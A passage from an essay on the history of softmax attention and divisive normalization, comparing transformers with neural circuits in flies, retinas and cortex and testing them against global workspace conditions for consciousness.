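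Information persists from layer to layer because each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector, but this also carries forward information that lost the competition. Ignition would preserve the selected content and inhibit competing content, so the survival of information to the last layer is not enough to establish a similar process.

Generating text one token at a time creates a loop. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and "dog" a probability of 0.49, and the program that runs it always picks the most probable token. The program adds only "cat" to the text that the model reads next, although a slight change in the probabilities would have reversed the result. If the program samples at random instead, it still adds only one of the two words. In both cases, the rule for choosing a token makes the outcome all-or-none, and the program applies it after all the attention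 heads have finished.

The chosen token then stays in the context, available to later heads, even if no head gives it much weight. Because it persists without continuing activity, it differs from the self-sustaining activity in the monkey model and is closer to the silent storage that workspace theorists predicted in the human experiment. An experimenter can test a neural circuit's memory by restoring the same input after a different history. This test isn't possible with a language model, because the earlier tokens are part of the input and changing them changes the input.

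## Whether softmax attention inherited a canonical computation

The softmax formula appeared in physics long before anyone used it for attention. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann worked out how often the molecules of a gas occupy states of different energy. In modern notation, the probability of a state with energy E_i at temperature T is

p_i = exp(−E_i / kT) / Σ_j exp(−E_j / kT)

where k is a physical constant. This is softmax with −E_i as the logit and 1/kT as the inverse temperature, which explains where that term comes from.

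In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a ratio rule from an assumption about choice. He supposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If diners choose soup three times as often as salad, adding a pie to the menu may draw diners away from both, but the odds between soup and salad stay at three to one. Each option i then has a strength v_i, and

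P(i) = v_i / Σ_j v_j

Luce's choice rule divides each option's strength by the sum of all the strengths, so strengths of 3, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the rule becomes softmax.

### How softmax entered machine learning

The name "softmax" comes from speech recognition. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990), John Bridle wanted a neural network's outputs to be the probabilities of different classes, such as words, so they had to be positive and sum to one. Exponentiating each output and dividing by the sum of the exponentials meets both conditions and keeps the outputs in the same order. Bridle called this softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the largest value.

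Softmax also had a practical advantage. With a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the correct class's probability, the derivative with respect to each logit is the output minus its target. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the derivative for that class's logit is −0.3, so training raises the logit.

Softmax also follows from a simple statistical model. Suppose each class produces measurements with a Gaussian distribution and a variance of 1, and all classes are equally common. The probability that a measurement came from a given class is then a softmax, in which each class's logit is minus half the squared distance from the measurement to that class's mean. If the measurement is 1 and two classes have means of 0 and 3, the logits are −0.5 and −2, and the first class has a probability of 0.82.

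An attention head does the same calculation if all its keys have the same length. Expanding the squared distance between a query q and a key k gives

−½‖q − k‖² = q·k − ½‖q‖² − ½‖k‖²

The last two terms are the same for every candidate, so they cancel in the softmax and leave only the dot product. Each weight is then the probability that the query came from the bell-shaped distribution centred on the corresponding key, and the derivation makes no reference to neurons.

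Bridle described his approach of building networks around statistical models as "engineering, not biology". His 15 references cover speech recognition, statistics and artificial networks. They include the Boltzmann machine, a 1985 network based on statistical physics, but no recordings from neurons. Heeger's 1992 model appeared after Bridle's paper, so Bridle could not have borrowed from it. Grossberg's 1973 network was early enough to be a source, but Bridle did not cite it.

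In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton used softmax to combine several networks in a "mixture of experts". A gating network computed softmax weights from the current input, which set how much each expert contributed. Softmax, previously a way to report a classification, now controlled how information from several sources was combined, as it does in an attention head.

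### From translation to transformers

Attention was introduced to machine translation to avoid compressing a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. Earlier networks generated the translation from that single vector, and their performance fell sharply on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate vector for each source word. Before producing each new word, their network scored all these vectors with a small neural network, turned the scores into weights with softmax, and used the weighted sum of the vectors.

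They interpreted each weight as the probability that a source word corresponds to the next word of the translation. Softmax therefore did the same job as in Bridle's classifier, with source words in place of classes. Because the weights change smoothly, they could train the scoring network together with the rest of the system.

They also gave a linguistic reason for spreading the weight over several words. To translate "the man" into French as "l'homme", a network has to use the word "man" to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'". A rule that matched "the" with a single French word would miss this. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, the new network scored 26.8, compared with 17.8 for the older design trained on the same sentences.

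Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the word "attention" after the equations, as an intuitive description of what the network does. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau traced the idea partly to translation exercises at school, in which his gaze moved back and forth between the two texts, and credited Bengio with the name. The SuperDataScience podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* includes a compatible account, in which Bahdanau arrived one morning with the idea and described it to Cho step by step on paper. Human gaze therefore influenced the design through everyday experience rather than through a model of visual neurons.

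*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) engages more with neuroscience. It describes a network with an external memory and compares that memory to working memory, citing research on the prefrontal cortex and on neurons that keep firing through a delay. To read from the memory, the network compares a key vector with each stored vector, multiplies the similarities by an inverse temperature that it also computes, and applies softmax. The paper relates this method to Hopfield networks, whose stored patterns act as attractors. This is a documented link to a neural model, but the model is of memory rather than competition between stimuli.

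The same system contains power-law normalization. After choosing a location, it can shift the weights to neighbouring locations, which may blur them. To sharpen them again, it computes

new w_i = w_iᵞ / Σ_j w_jᵞ

This is Heeger's equation without the constant. If a shift has spread the weight over three locations as 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, an exponent of 2 changes the weights to 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015. Graves and colleagues justified this step only as a way to counter the blurring. They also did not try to reproduce the limited capacity of human working memory, which they were "happy to exceed".

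Later comparisons with neuroscience are weaker evidence of descent. The survey *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) likens the memory system's matching by content to bottom-up attention and the later steps to the top-down stage of VOCUS, a computer-vision system. But the key comes from the network's controller, so matching by content looks at least as much like a top-down search for something specific. Since the resemblance can plausibly be described in opposite ways, it is little evidence of where the idea came from.

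Vaswani and colleagues cited the 2014 translation paper for one form of attention and adopted a dot-product form with the scaling described earlier. They cited no neuroscience. They did cite a mixture-of-experts paper from earlier in 2017 by their co-author Noam Shazeer and others, so at least one of the transformer's designers had worked directly with softmax gating.

### Ratio rules in models of visual attention

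Psychologists had meanwhile developed rules for attention that look much like a transformer's. In 1990 Claus Bundesen published a theory of visual attention that combined Luce's work on choice with a race between possible perceptions. Let η(x, j) be the strength of the sensory evidence that object x has feature j, and let π_j, the pertinence of the feature, be its current importance to the viewer. The object's attentional weight is

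w_x = Σ_j η(x, j) π_j

The speed at which the viewer comes to see object x as belonging to category i is then

v(x, i) = η(x, i) β_i w_x / Σ_z w_z

where β_i is a bias towards using that category. The sum in the denominator covers all objects in view. The objects race to enter a short-term store that holds about four of them.

Bundesen's rule for attentional weights resembles an attention head without the exponential. Each weight is a dot product in which the pertinences act as a query and the evidence about an object's features acts as a key. The evidence for the category plays a role similar to a value. Suppose that a viewer has to report red letters, so that only red has any pertinence. If the evidence for red is 0.9 for one letter and 0.1 for another, the first letter gets 90 per cent of the total weight. Doubling the pertinence of red doubles both weights, so the first letter's share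 stays the same. If an attention head used 0.9 and 0.1 as logits, the first letter would get 69 per cent, and doubling the query would raise this to 83 per cent.

Softmax itself appeared in a neural model in 1995, when Nowlan and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski modelled motion processing in MT. Many small parts of a moving image give misleading information about an object's direction, so one part of their model estimated local motion while another estimated which positions were reliable. The second part used softmax to assign weights across positions, and the model then took the weighted sum of the local estimates. Bahdanau's network did something close to this 19 years later. The softmax gating in the 1995 model resembles the mixture of experts that Nowlan had helped to develop, so in this case the technique moved from machine learning into neuroscience.

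In 1999 Dale Lee, Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Jochen Braun measured how well people could discriminate faint patterns, both with full attention and while doing a second task. They explained the difference with a related idea, a normalization model in which attention raises the exponents and so makes the competition closer to winner-take-all. Since the exponent acts as an inverse temperature, attention in their model sharpens a softmax over the logarithms of the drives. In Reynolds and Heeger's model, by contrast, attention adds a bias to particular candidates.

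### Ancestor, cousin or independent solution

Calling normalization a "precursor" of softmax attention could mean that machine-learning researchers borrowed from it, that both came from a common source, or only that normalization came first and solved a similar problem.

When machine learning borrows an idea from neuroscience, there is usually evidence of it. According to *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, the perceptron, an early network that could learn, was inspired by the brain, and the layered and convolutional designs of image networks were closely linked to knowledge of the visual system. Divisive normalization itself also entered machine learning this way. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton added "local response normalization" to an influential image classifier and said it was inspired by inhibition between real neurons. Their formula adds a constant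 to the summed squared activities of a few neighbouring units, raises the total to a power, and divides a unit's activity by the result.

This formula kept the positive constant and the local pool of the neural models, as one would expect of a copy. Softmax attention originally had neither. Transformer designers later added a constant so that a head could attend to nothing, and short windows mainly to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Together with the missing citations and Bahdanau's recollection, this makes it unlikely that softmax attention descends from Heeger's model or from biased competition. The evidence against descent is stronger for the equations than for the general idea, because papers do not cite everything that shaped them and the concept of attention came from psychology. Some machine-learning researchers were also openly imitating eye movements in 2014, when Volodymyr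 Mnih and colleagues published a network that processed an image as a series of small glimpses.

"Cousin" best describes Nowlan and Sejnowski's model, because it shares with transformers the softmax gating that came into use around 1990. The word fits Bundesen's theory less well. The theory derives from Luce's choice rule, but Bridle did not cite Luce, so the theory and softmax attention have no documented common source.

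Softmax attention is best described as a solution reached independently of the models of Heeger and of Reynolds and Heeger, to a similar problem. The history of the formula makes this plausible. Boltzmann started from the energy of molecules, Luce from the consistency of choices and Bridle from the probabilities of words, and all three arrived at a formula that gives each item a share of a total. Any system that must divide a fixed amount among competitors according to their strength is likely to use a rule of this kind.

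### Normalization in flies, retinas and cortex

Normalization may have arisen more than once in biology, since it occurs in very different nervous systems. The fruit fly *Drosophila* provides one of the clearest examples. All the receptor neurons with the same type of odour receptor connect to one small cluster in the fly's antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing in its brain. Projection neurons then carry the signal from each cluster to the rest of the brain, and neurons between the clusters let them inhibit one another.

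Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, used this arrangement to control a neuron's own input and the activity of its competitors separately. A "private" odour activated only the receptor type that drives the recorded neuron. A "public" odour activated many other types but not that one. Mixing the two at different concentrations showed that the public odour suppressed the response to the private one, and drugs that block inhibition removed the effect. The following equation described the responses:

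R = R_max I^1.5 / (I^1.5 + σ^1.5 + s^1.5)

I is the firing rate of the receptor neurons that drive the cell, R_max is the cell's maximum response, and s is the suppression from the other clusters. The suppression grew in proportion to the total activity of all the receptor neurons.

Suppose R_max is 1 and σ is 10. Without the public odour, inputs of 20 and 100 give responses of 0.74 and 0.97. If the public odour adds a suppression of 20, these fall to 0.42 and 0.89, so the response to the weak input drops by 42 per cent and the response to the strong one by 8 per cent. If inhibition scaled the output instead, both responses would drop by the same percentage. The data fitted the equation above better than they fitted this alternative or two models that subtract the inhibition.

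The researchers then used the equation to predict responses to odours they had not used to build the model. Using only the neuron's own input and the total receptor activity, the equation accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the responses of one type of projection neuron and 87 per cent in another. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to known responses, although it covers only two types of neuron.

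The fly's circuit is closer to softmax than the visual cortex is, in that its pool includes nearly all the receptor types. Strongly activating just one other type caused only weak suppression. But each cluster has its own sensitivity to the total, whereas all the candidates in a softmax share the same denominator.

The retina normalizes signals before they reach the brain. Light levels vary by a factor of about ten billion between environments, far more than a neuron's firing rate can. Photoreceptors adjust to the background level, so their response is approximately I / (I + I_m), where I is the light from one point and I_m is the average. A spot with an intensity of 120 on a background of 100 gives a response of 0.55, and so does a spot of 1,200 on a background of 1,000. The response therefore depends on contrast rather than absolute brightness.

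Much of the classic evidence from V1 comes from anaesthetized animals. Concetta Morrone and colleagues demonstrated cross-orientation suppression in cats in 1982, and Matteo Carandini, Heeger and Anthony Movshon tested the normalization model in macaques in 1997. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, found normalization in awake mice, so the effect does not depend on anaesthesia. Its range of strengths was similar to that reported in cats and macaques, but the species and methods differ, so this comparison cannot show whether anaesthesia changes the strength.

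Researchers have also used normalization to explain how neurons combine different senses and represent value. In MST, an area next to MT, neurons combine visual motion with signals from the balance organs to estimate the direction the body is moving. Each signal contributes to both the response and the denominator, so a weak signal from one sense can reduce a strong response to the other. In a parietal area that guides eye movements, a neuron fires more as the juice reward for looking at its target increases, and less as the rewards for the other targets increase.

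The nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, sometimes obeys Luce's assumption when choosing among odours, and sometimes violates it. The assumption is that other options should not affect the odds between two of them. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization in chemosensory pathways* accounts for both patterns with a model in which the normalization pool depends on the circuit. A softmax over fixed logits could reproduce only the choices that obey the assumption.

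The label "canonical neural computation" refers to the calculation rather than the circuit. In the fly, normalization depends on inhibition between clusters, and brief changes in connection strength are crucial in a later model from *Short-Term Plasticity Regulates Both Divisive Normalization and Adaptive Responses in Drosophila Olfactory System*. In V1, blocking one of the main types of inhibitory receptor leaves some forms of normalization intact. These differences make it more plausible that normalization arose independently several times than that all these animals inherited one circuit.

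However, the term "normalization" may cover more than one process even within a single area. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that the layers of V1 differ in the size, tuning and timing of their normalization. The equation is also flexible enough to fit many kinds of suppression, which may make normalization look more uniform than it is.

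### What normalization may be for

Theorists have proposed several functions for normalization, and one circuit may serve more than one of them:

- It makes good use of a limited range. Adjusting to the background lets a photoreceptor signal small differences in both dim and bright light.
- It separates the identity of a stimulus from its strength. A fly can recognise an odour at different concentrations if the pattern of activity across neurons stays roughly the same.
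- It reduces redundancy. In the fly's receptor neurons, a single factor that mainly reflects the intensity of the odour accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in responses. In Olsen and colleagues' simulations, inhibition between clusters made the projection neurons' responses less correlated.
- It makes responses easier to interpret. If the total activity is constant, a later neuron can estimate a property such as direction from a simple weighted sum.
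- It selects. With an exponent above 1, the strongest input gets a disproportionate share of the response.
- It keeps networks stable. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* lists the prevention of runaway excitation among its benefits, along with more efficient learning.

Softmax attention shares the selective function of divisive normalization. It is less suited to separating a stimulus's identity from its strength, because multiplying all the logits by the same factor changes the weights.

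### Gain control inside a transformer

Other parts of a transformer are better suited to that task. In 2016 Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton introduced layer normalization, or LayerNorm, to make networks faster to train. It takes the vector of one token, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. In 2019 Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. For a vector with d entries, RMSNorm computes

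y_i = g_i x_i / √(ε + (1/d) Σ_j x_j²)

where g_i is a gain that the model learns and ε is a very small constant. The original transformer used LayerNorm, while many later models, including Meta's Llama series, use RMSNorm.

Squaring both sides shows how close RMSNorm is to the neural model:

y_i² = g_i² x_i² / (ε + (1/d) Σ_j x_j²)

This is Heeger's equation with an exponent of 2, ε in place of σ², and an average over the pool instead of a sum. The table compares the three operations, with all gains equal to 1 and ε close to zero.

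| Input | Softmax | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 1.51, 0.76, 0.38 | 1.34, −0.27, −1.07 |
| Doubled: 8, 4, 2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.002 | 1.51, 0.76, 0.38 | 1.34, −0.27, −1.07 |
| One added: 5, 3, 2 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 1.40, 0.84, 0.56 | 1.34, −0.27, −1.07 |

Olsen and colleagues define gain control as negative feedback that keeps a system's output within a given range. RMSNorm and LayerNorm have no feedback loop, but they also keep the output in range, since doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. An attention head limits its output too, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. But a larger input makes softmax more selective instead of reducing its sensitivity. RMSNorm is therefore the closest match to sensory gain control. LayerNorm is slightly less similar because it also subtracts the mean.

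The pools also differ. In V1, a neuron's pool can include both other features and other positions. In a transformer, RMSNorm and LayerNorm pool the features of one token, while softmax pools the candidate tokens in one head. In designs that apply RMSNorm just before attention, doubling a token's vector doesn't change its queries and keys, so a token cannot receive more attention simply by having larger activity across all its features.

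RMSNorm still lacks some properties of normalization in the brain. The constant in its denominator is typically around 10⁻⁵ or less, so it removes almost all information about the overall strength of the input, whereas a V1 neuron responds less to a faint pattern than to a strong one. RMSNorm's gains are also fixed after training, while an attention field changes with the task.

### The argument from canonicity

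The presence of normalization in a transformer is not enough to show that the transformer has a global workspace if normalization also occurs in systems without a working one. The retina and the fly's antennal lobe normalize signals before any later system could broadcast them. V1 continues to normalize under anaesthesia, when, according to workspace theory, conscious access should have stopped.

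Such evidence can add little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a system a 10 per cent chance of having a workspace, and that all systems with a workspace use normalization, as do 90 per cent of systems without one. Learning that the system uses normalization then raises the chance only to 11 per cent. This would be true even if Vaswani and colleagues had copied Reynolds and Heeger's equation, because the calculation does not depend on where the normalization came from.

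The inference fails even if a fly or an anaesthetized macaque has a workspace when it is awake, which is possible. The macaque's V1 normalizes whether or not the workspace is operating, and a projection neuron in the fly needs only its own input and the total receptor activity to normalize its response.

However, a common computation can be an important part of a rare system. Neurons everywhere add up their inputs, and a workspace could not function without neurons that do so. Normalization could also be necessary if a workspace has to compare signals from different systems. If visual signals ranged from 0 to 100 and auditory signals from 0 to 10, an unremarkable visual signal of 40 would outweigh an exceptional auditory signal of 9 unless something first put them on a common scale.

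Normalization may also influence which contents reach awareness. *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* describes it as one way the brain regulates competition between representations "vying for visual awareness". *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex during object-based attention* notes that the model can predict winner-take-all responses as well as averages, so the same equation could produce the sharper selection needed by a store that holds only one item. Neither point shows that conscious access depends on normalization. To test that, an experiment would have to weaken normalization without changing stimulus strength, then check whether what people or animals report changes.

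## What a workspace needs beyond normalized competition

Competition for entry is only one part of global workspace theory. The theory also makes claims about what competes, where the winner goes and which systems can then use it. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned these claims into conditions that researchers can check in an artificial system. They did so in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what scientific theories of consciousness imply for AI, and followed it in 2026 with *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. With Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, they restate the workspace conditions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses to a study of language models:

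- The system has several specialised modules, which work in parallel and can each do sophisticated work of their own.
- The modules connect to a workspace with a limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and requires selective attention.
- All the modules receive the information in the workspace.
- What enters the workspace depends on what it already contains, so it can direct the modules through the steps of a complex task.

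The 2023 wording of the last condition referred to attention that depends on the state of the system. The newer wording is stricter because it requires the selection to depend on the workspace itself.

### Testing a single attention head

Softmax attention does not create modules. A head compares a query with keys and takes a weighted average of the values, using the same formula whether the keys and values come from one system or many. A trained transformer may contain groups of components that work like modules, but this depends on what it has learned. V1 neurons work in parallel and have different preferences, but dividing their drives by the activity of a shared pool likewise does not turn them into subsystems that can recognise a face or plan a movement.

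The capacity limit is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to each query separately. For one query and 1,000 candidates, a head in the original transformer reduces 64,000 numbers (64 for each value) to 64. The head does this for every token, so 1,000 tokens produce 64,000 numbers again. The eight heads together return 512 numbers per token, as many as the token's vector contains. Softmax limits each candidate's share for a single query, but it doesn't limit how many candidates the layer as a whole can pass on. Normalization similarly limits the firing rates of V1 neurons without limiting how many objects they can represent at once.

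A head's output is added to one token's vector. Later layers can use it, but earlier layers cannot, and other tokens receive it only if their own heads attend to it. V1 sends its output to several areas, including V2 and MT. In both cases, dividing by a pool does not determine which parts of the system receive the result.

Softmax attention does best on the last condition, at least as that condition was worded in 2023, because each query depends on the token's current vector. But sensory gain control also meets that version, since a V1 neuron's gain can change with the animal's task and a photoreceptor's sensitivity depends on the background light to which it has adapted. The stricter wording requires a workspace whose contents can influence the selection, and neither equation includes one.

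### When one object wins everywhere

*Competitive brain activity in visual attention* (Duncan, Humphreys and Ward, 1997) extended biased competition from single neurons to whole brain systems. Its integrated competition hypothesis rests on three principles. First, visual input activates many systems, including sensory and motor ones, and within most of them a gain for one object means a loss for the others. Second, an object that becomes dominant in one system tends to become dominant in the rest. Third, the current task can start this process by priming neurons in any system that represents a relevant property.

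Suppose a person is looking for something red. The task primes neurons that respond to red, which helps a red object win the competition in areas that process colour. The object then tends to win in areas that process shape and location, and in those that plan eye and hand movements, even though nothing primed its shape or location. The network settles into a state where different systems work on different properties of the same object. Duncan and colleagues identified this state with focused attention.

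The hypothesis needs some way for the systems to agree on an object. Duncan and colleagues did not commit to a mechanism, but they gave as an example SLAM, a 1990 model by Phaf, van der Heijden and Hudson. It has separate modules for colour, shape and location, and further modules for pairs of properties, such as colour and shape. If the display contains a red O and a green X, and red wins in the colour module, it supports the unit for "red O", which in turn supports O in the shape module.

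Softmax can illustrate the effect, although SLAM uses different equations. Suppose the logits are 1 for red and 0 for green in the colour module, and 0 for O and 0.2 for X in the shape module. Without links between the modules, red and X win, even though they belong to different objects. Now let each feature's logit increase by twice the weight of the same object's feature in the other module, and repeat this until the weights settle.

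| | Red | Green | O | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Linked modules, first round | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Linked modules, settled | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The red O now wins in both modules. Both versions use softmax, so the agreement comes entirely from the links.

Chelazzi and Desimone reported in 1994 that V4 behaved roughly as the hypothesis predicts during visual search. V4 neurons showed little extra firing for the target while the monkey waited for the array, which suggests that the task had not primed them directly. But after the array appeared, as the monkey prepared its eye movement, their responses to nontarget objects fell. The outcome of competition in IT could have influenced V4 through feedback connections.

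The hypothesis also predicts that if a loss of competitive strength spreads from one system to the rest, damage to many different structures should cause extinction, in which an object on a patient's unimpaired side makes an object on the other side harder to notice. In 1952, Morris Bender described extinction after many kinds of damage, including extinction of touch after damage to the spinal cord or the nerves outside it. A large series of patients published in 1994 showed visual extinction after damage to a broad range of brain structures. Treatments for neglect also support the hypothesis. Moving the left hand, patching one eye and stimulating the balance organs act on different systems, yet each has reduced neglect of the left side.

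Most of this evidence concerns agreement about a side of space, which is a weaker finding than agreement about an object. Ward and Goodrich tested objects in 1996. They asked two patients to detect drawings on either side, and the patients failed to report a drawing on the affected side less often when it showed a familiar object than when it showed a nonsense shape. Familiarity therefore partly compensated for the spatial bias, even though the patients did not have to identify the drawings.

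There are also exceptions. In experiments by Spence and Driver, irrelevant sounds drew visual attention to one side, but irrelevant visual stimuli did not draw auditory attention in the same way. Some patients show neglect in one sense but not in another. Duncan and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet clear when integration would be strong or weak. Because the hypothesis doesn't specify when systems should agree, it is consistent with both agreement and a lack of agreement.

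Agreement across systems is the most workspace-like part of biased competition. It makes one object's properties available together for speech and action, and, according to Duncan and colleagues, it severely limits the brain's ability to work on different tasks at once. A normalization equation for V4 or MT doesn't describe this agreement, because it covers competition within one population. But integrated competition has no central store. Duncan and colleagues argued that no localized system is responsible for visual attention, so the systems could agree through pairwise links, which would provide many of the benefits of a broadcast without a workspace.

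### Separate pools in a transformer

In a transformer, softmax operates separately for each head, layer and token. Two heads in the same layer can therefore give the most weight to different candidates for what "it" refers to, such as "chicken" and "road". The layer passes on both outputs, whereas a network with integrated competition would tend to settle on one candidate.

This independence is intentional. Vaswani and colleagues introduced several heads so that a token could draw different kinds of information from different positions, which a single average would blur together. Keeping both the chicken and the road may be better for understanding a sentence than choosing between them.

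Heads in later layers can still respond to what earlier ones have selected. If a head in the third layer adds information about the chicken to the vector for "it", the queries in the fourth layer can change accordingly. Training can also produce a kind of agreement, as in the image classifiers that Herr and colleagues studied, where different queries in the late layers largely selected the same tokens. But the model has to learn this, whereas in SLAM the support between modules is part of the architecture.

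### Attention without awareness

Even if a competition selects one object, the person may not become aware of it. Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in *Attention and consciousness: two distinct brain processes* (2007) that attention and consciousness can each occur without the other. Erotic pictures can attract attention to their location even when a stronger image in the other eye makes them invisible. People busy with a demanding task at the centre of gaze can still tell whether a briefly flashed photograph elsewhere contains an animal, which suggests that awareness can occur without attention.

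In 2011 Masataka Watanabe and colleagues varied attention and visibility independently while measuring human V1 activity with fMRI. They used a flashing pattern to make a target visible or invisible, and had participants attend either to the target or to letters at the centre of gaze. Attending to the target clearly increased the V1 signal, but its visibility had little or no effect. This suggests that attention can change V1 activity even when people are unaware of the stimulus.

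Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger disputed the second half of the result in 2013. They found smaller responses in early visual cortex when the flashing pattern and the target were shown to different eyes than when they were shown to the same eye. This happened even with high-contrast targets that remained visible. They concluded that the flashing pattern reduces neural gain, as if the target had a lower contrast. V1 may therefore be sensitive to the suppression that makes a target invisible, but a reduced response in V1 is not enough to remove the target from awareness.

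Workspace theorists can accept attention without awareness because they regard attention as necessary but not sufficient for awareness. In 2006, Dehaene, Changeux, Naccache and colleagues argued that a stimulus becomes conscious only if it is strong enough and receives attention, so a weak stimulus can remain subliminal even with attention, and a strong one can remain "preconscious" without it. Awareness without attention would be a more serious problem for them, but the animal experiment does not establish it because the central task may leave some attention for the photograph.

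This reply makes selection a condition for entering the workspace, which leaves room for normalization to affect what people see. Li, Carrasco and Heeger (2015), in *Deconstructing Interocular Suppression*, modelled how a pattern in one eye can make a pattern in the other invisible. Their equation for a neuron that prefers input from the left eye is

R_L = A_x A_v E_Lⁿ / (S_L + w S_R + σⁿ)

Here E_L is the drive from the left eye, S_L and S_R are the suppression from the left and right eyes, and w determines how strongly the right eye contributes. A_x is the gain from attention that the competing pattern attracts, and A_v is the gain from attention that the task requires. The competitor therefore suppresses the target in two ways, by adding to the pool and by drawing attention away.

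For example, let n and w be 1 and σ be 0.2, and suppose the pool sums the drives. By itself, a target with a drive of 1 produces a response of 1/1.2 = 0.83. An equally strong competitor in the other eye reduces this to 1/2.2 = 0.45. If attention also doubles the competitor's drive and halves the target's, the response falls to 0.5/2.7 = 0.19.

Li and colleagues tested the model on four people, who judged which way a target tilted while a competitor at right angles to it dominated their vision. Competitors 1.5 and 2.5 degrees wide reduced performance as a loss of response gain would. A competitor 8 degrees wide changed contrast gain instead, even when its centre and surround were shown to different eyes. The model predicted these results and did better than a version in which attention favoured one eye. However, the experiment measured how well people judged the tilt, so it did not separate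 poor discrimination from a lack of awareness. The equation also does not include any means of sending a visible target to other systems.

### The case for a workspace in transformers

Softmax attention allows broader competition than early vision does, which could favour a workspace. A V1 neuron's normalization pool covers a small part of the visual field, whereas an attention head can compare all the earlier tokens in its context. In a model that turns both images and text into tokens, visual and verbal content can compete directly. Workspace theory requires competition this broad, but among modules rather than tokens, which are only positions in the input.

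A transformer also has something like a broadcast channel. All layers read and write a running state at each token position, which interpretability researchers call the "residual stream". Information that one layer adds is available to every later layer. Attention heads can also copy it to later positions, and generated text carries it back to the first layer.

A layer writes to the residual stream by addition, so new content does not have to displace what is already there. Some competition can still arise when the next layer normalizes the vector. Suppose the vector has two perpendicular components, each of length 1, and a layer amplifies one of them to 10. Rescaling the vector to its original length leaves components of 1.41 and 0.14, so the second has shrunk by 86 per cent although nothing was subtracted from it. RMSNorm rescales vectors in this way and resembles sensory gain control.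 If a workspace in the residual stream has a limited capacity, RMSNorm could contribute to that limit even without softmax.

### Designing a workspace

Anirudh Goyal, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a workspace into neural networks in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). Their networks contain many specialised modules and a few memory slots. Each slot supplies a query and the modules supply keys, and the modules with the best matches write to the slot. All the modules then read from the slots using their own queries. With 100 modules and eight slots, writing and reading require 1,600 comparisons, while comparing each module with every other would take about 10,000.

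This design comes close to meeting all the conditions, including the strict form of the last one, because a slot's current content determines the query that selects its next content. The researchers reported that it improved on pairwise attention in several tasks, such as recognising equilateral triangles. Both steps use softmax, as does pairwise attention, but here all the modules must share a few slots. In one version, only a fixed number of top-scoring modules may write, which excludes the others completely, whereas ordinary softmax would give each of them at least a little weight.

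Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini looked for the workspace outside the neural network, in language agents. These programs combine a language model with stored memories, plans and observations, usually as text. A well-known example is the generative agents of Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023), which populated a simulated town. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) argues that if global workspace theory is correct, language agents could easily be made conscious, if they are not already.

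Before one of these agents acts, the program scores the agent's memories for recency, importance and relevance to the situation. It rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three, and puts the highest-ranking memories in the language model's prompt. The prompt has limited room, and the same text can then serve planning, conversation and reflection. The program ranks the memories without a softmax. The language model applies softmax attention only when it reads the prompt, after the program has chosen the contents of the proposed workspace.

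The argument depends on what counts as a module. In many language agents, planning and reflection are separate requests to the same language model, with different instructions. They have different functions, but they may not be the kind of independent specialists Baars described.

### Searching for a workspace inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether training had produced a workspace that nobody had designed. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since people can usually report what they are conscious of, they first looked for content the model could put into words.

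A small change to the residual stream in one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, approximates this effect. The researchers averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream in layer ℓ at token t. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that normally turns the final state into scores for each possible token gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. Strengthening the residual stream in the direction for "spider", for instance, makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging over prompts reduces effects that are peculiar to a single context.

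The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. They define the J-space as everything that a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can represent when added with positive weights. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

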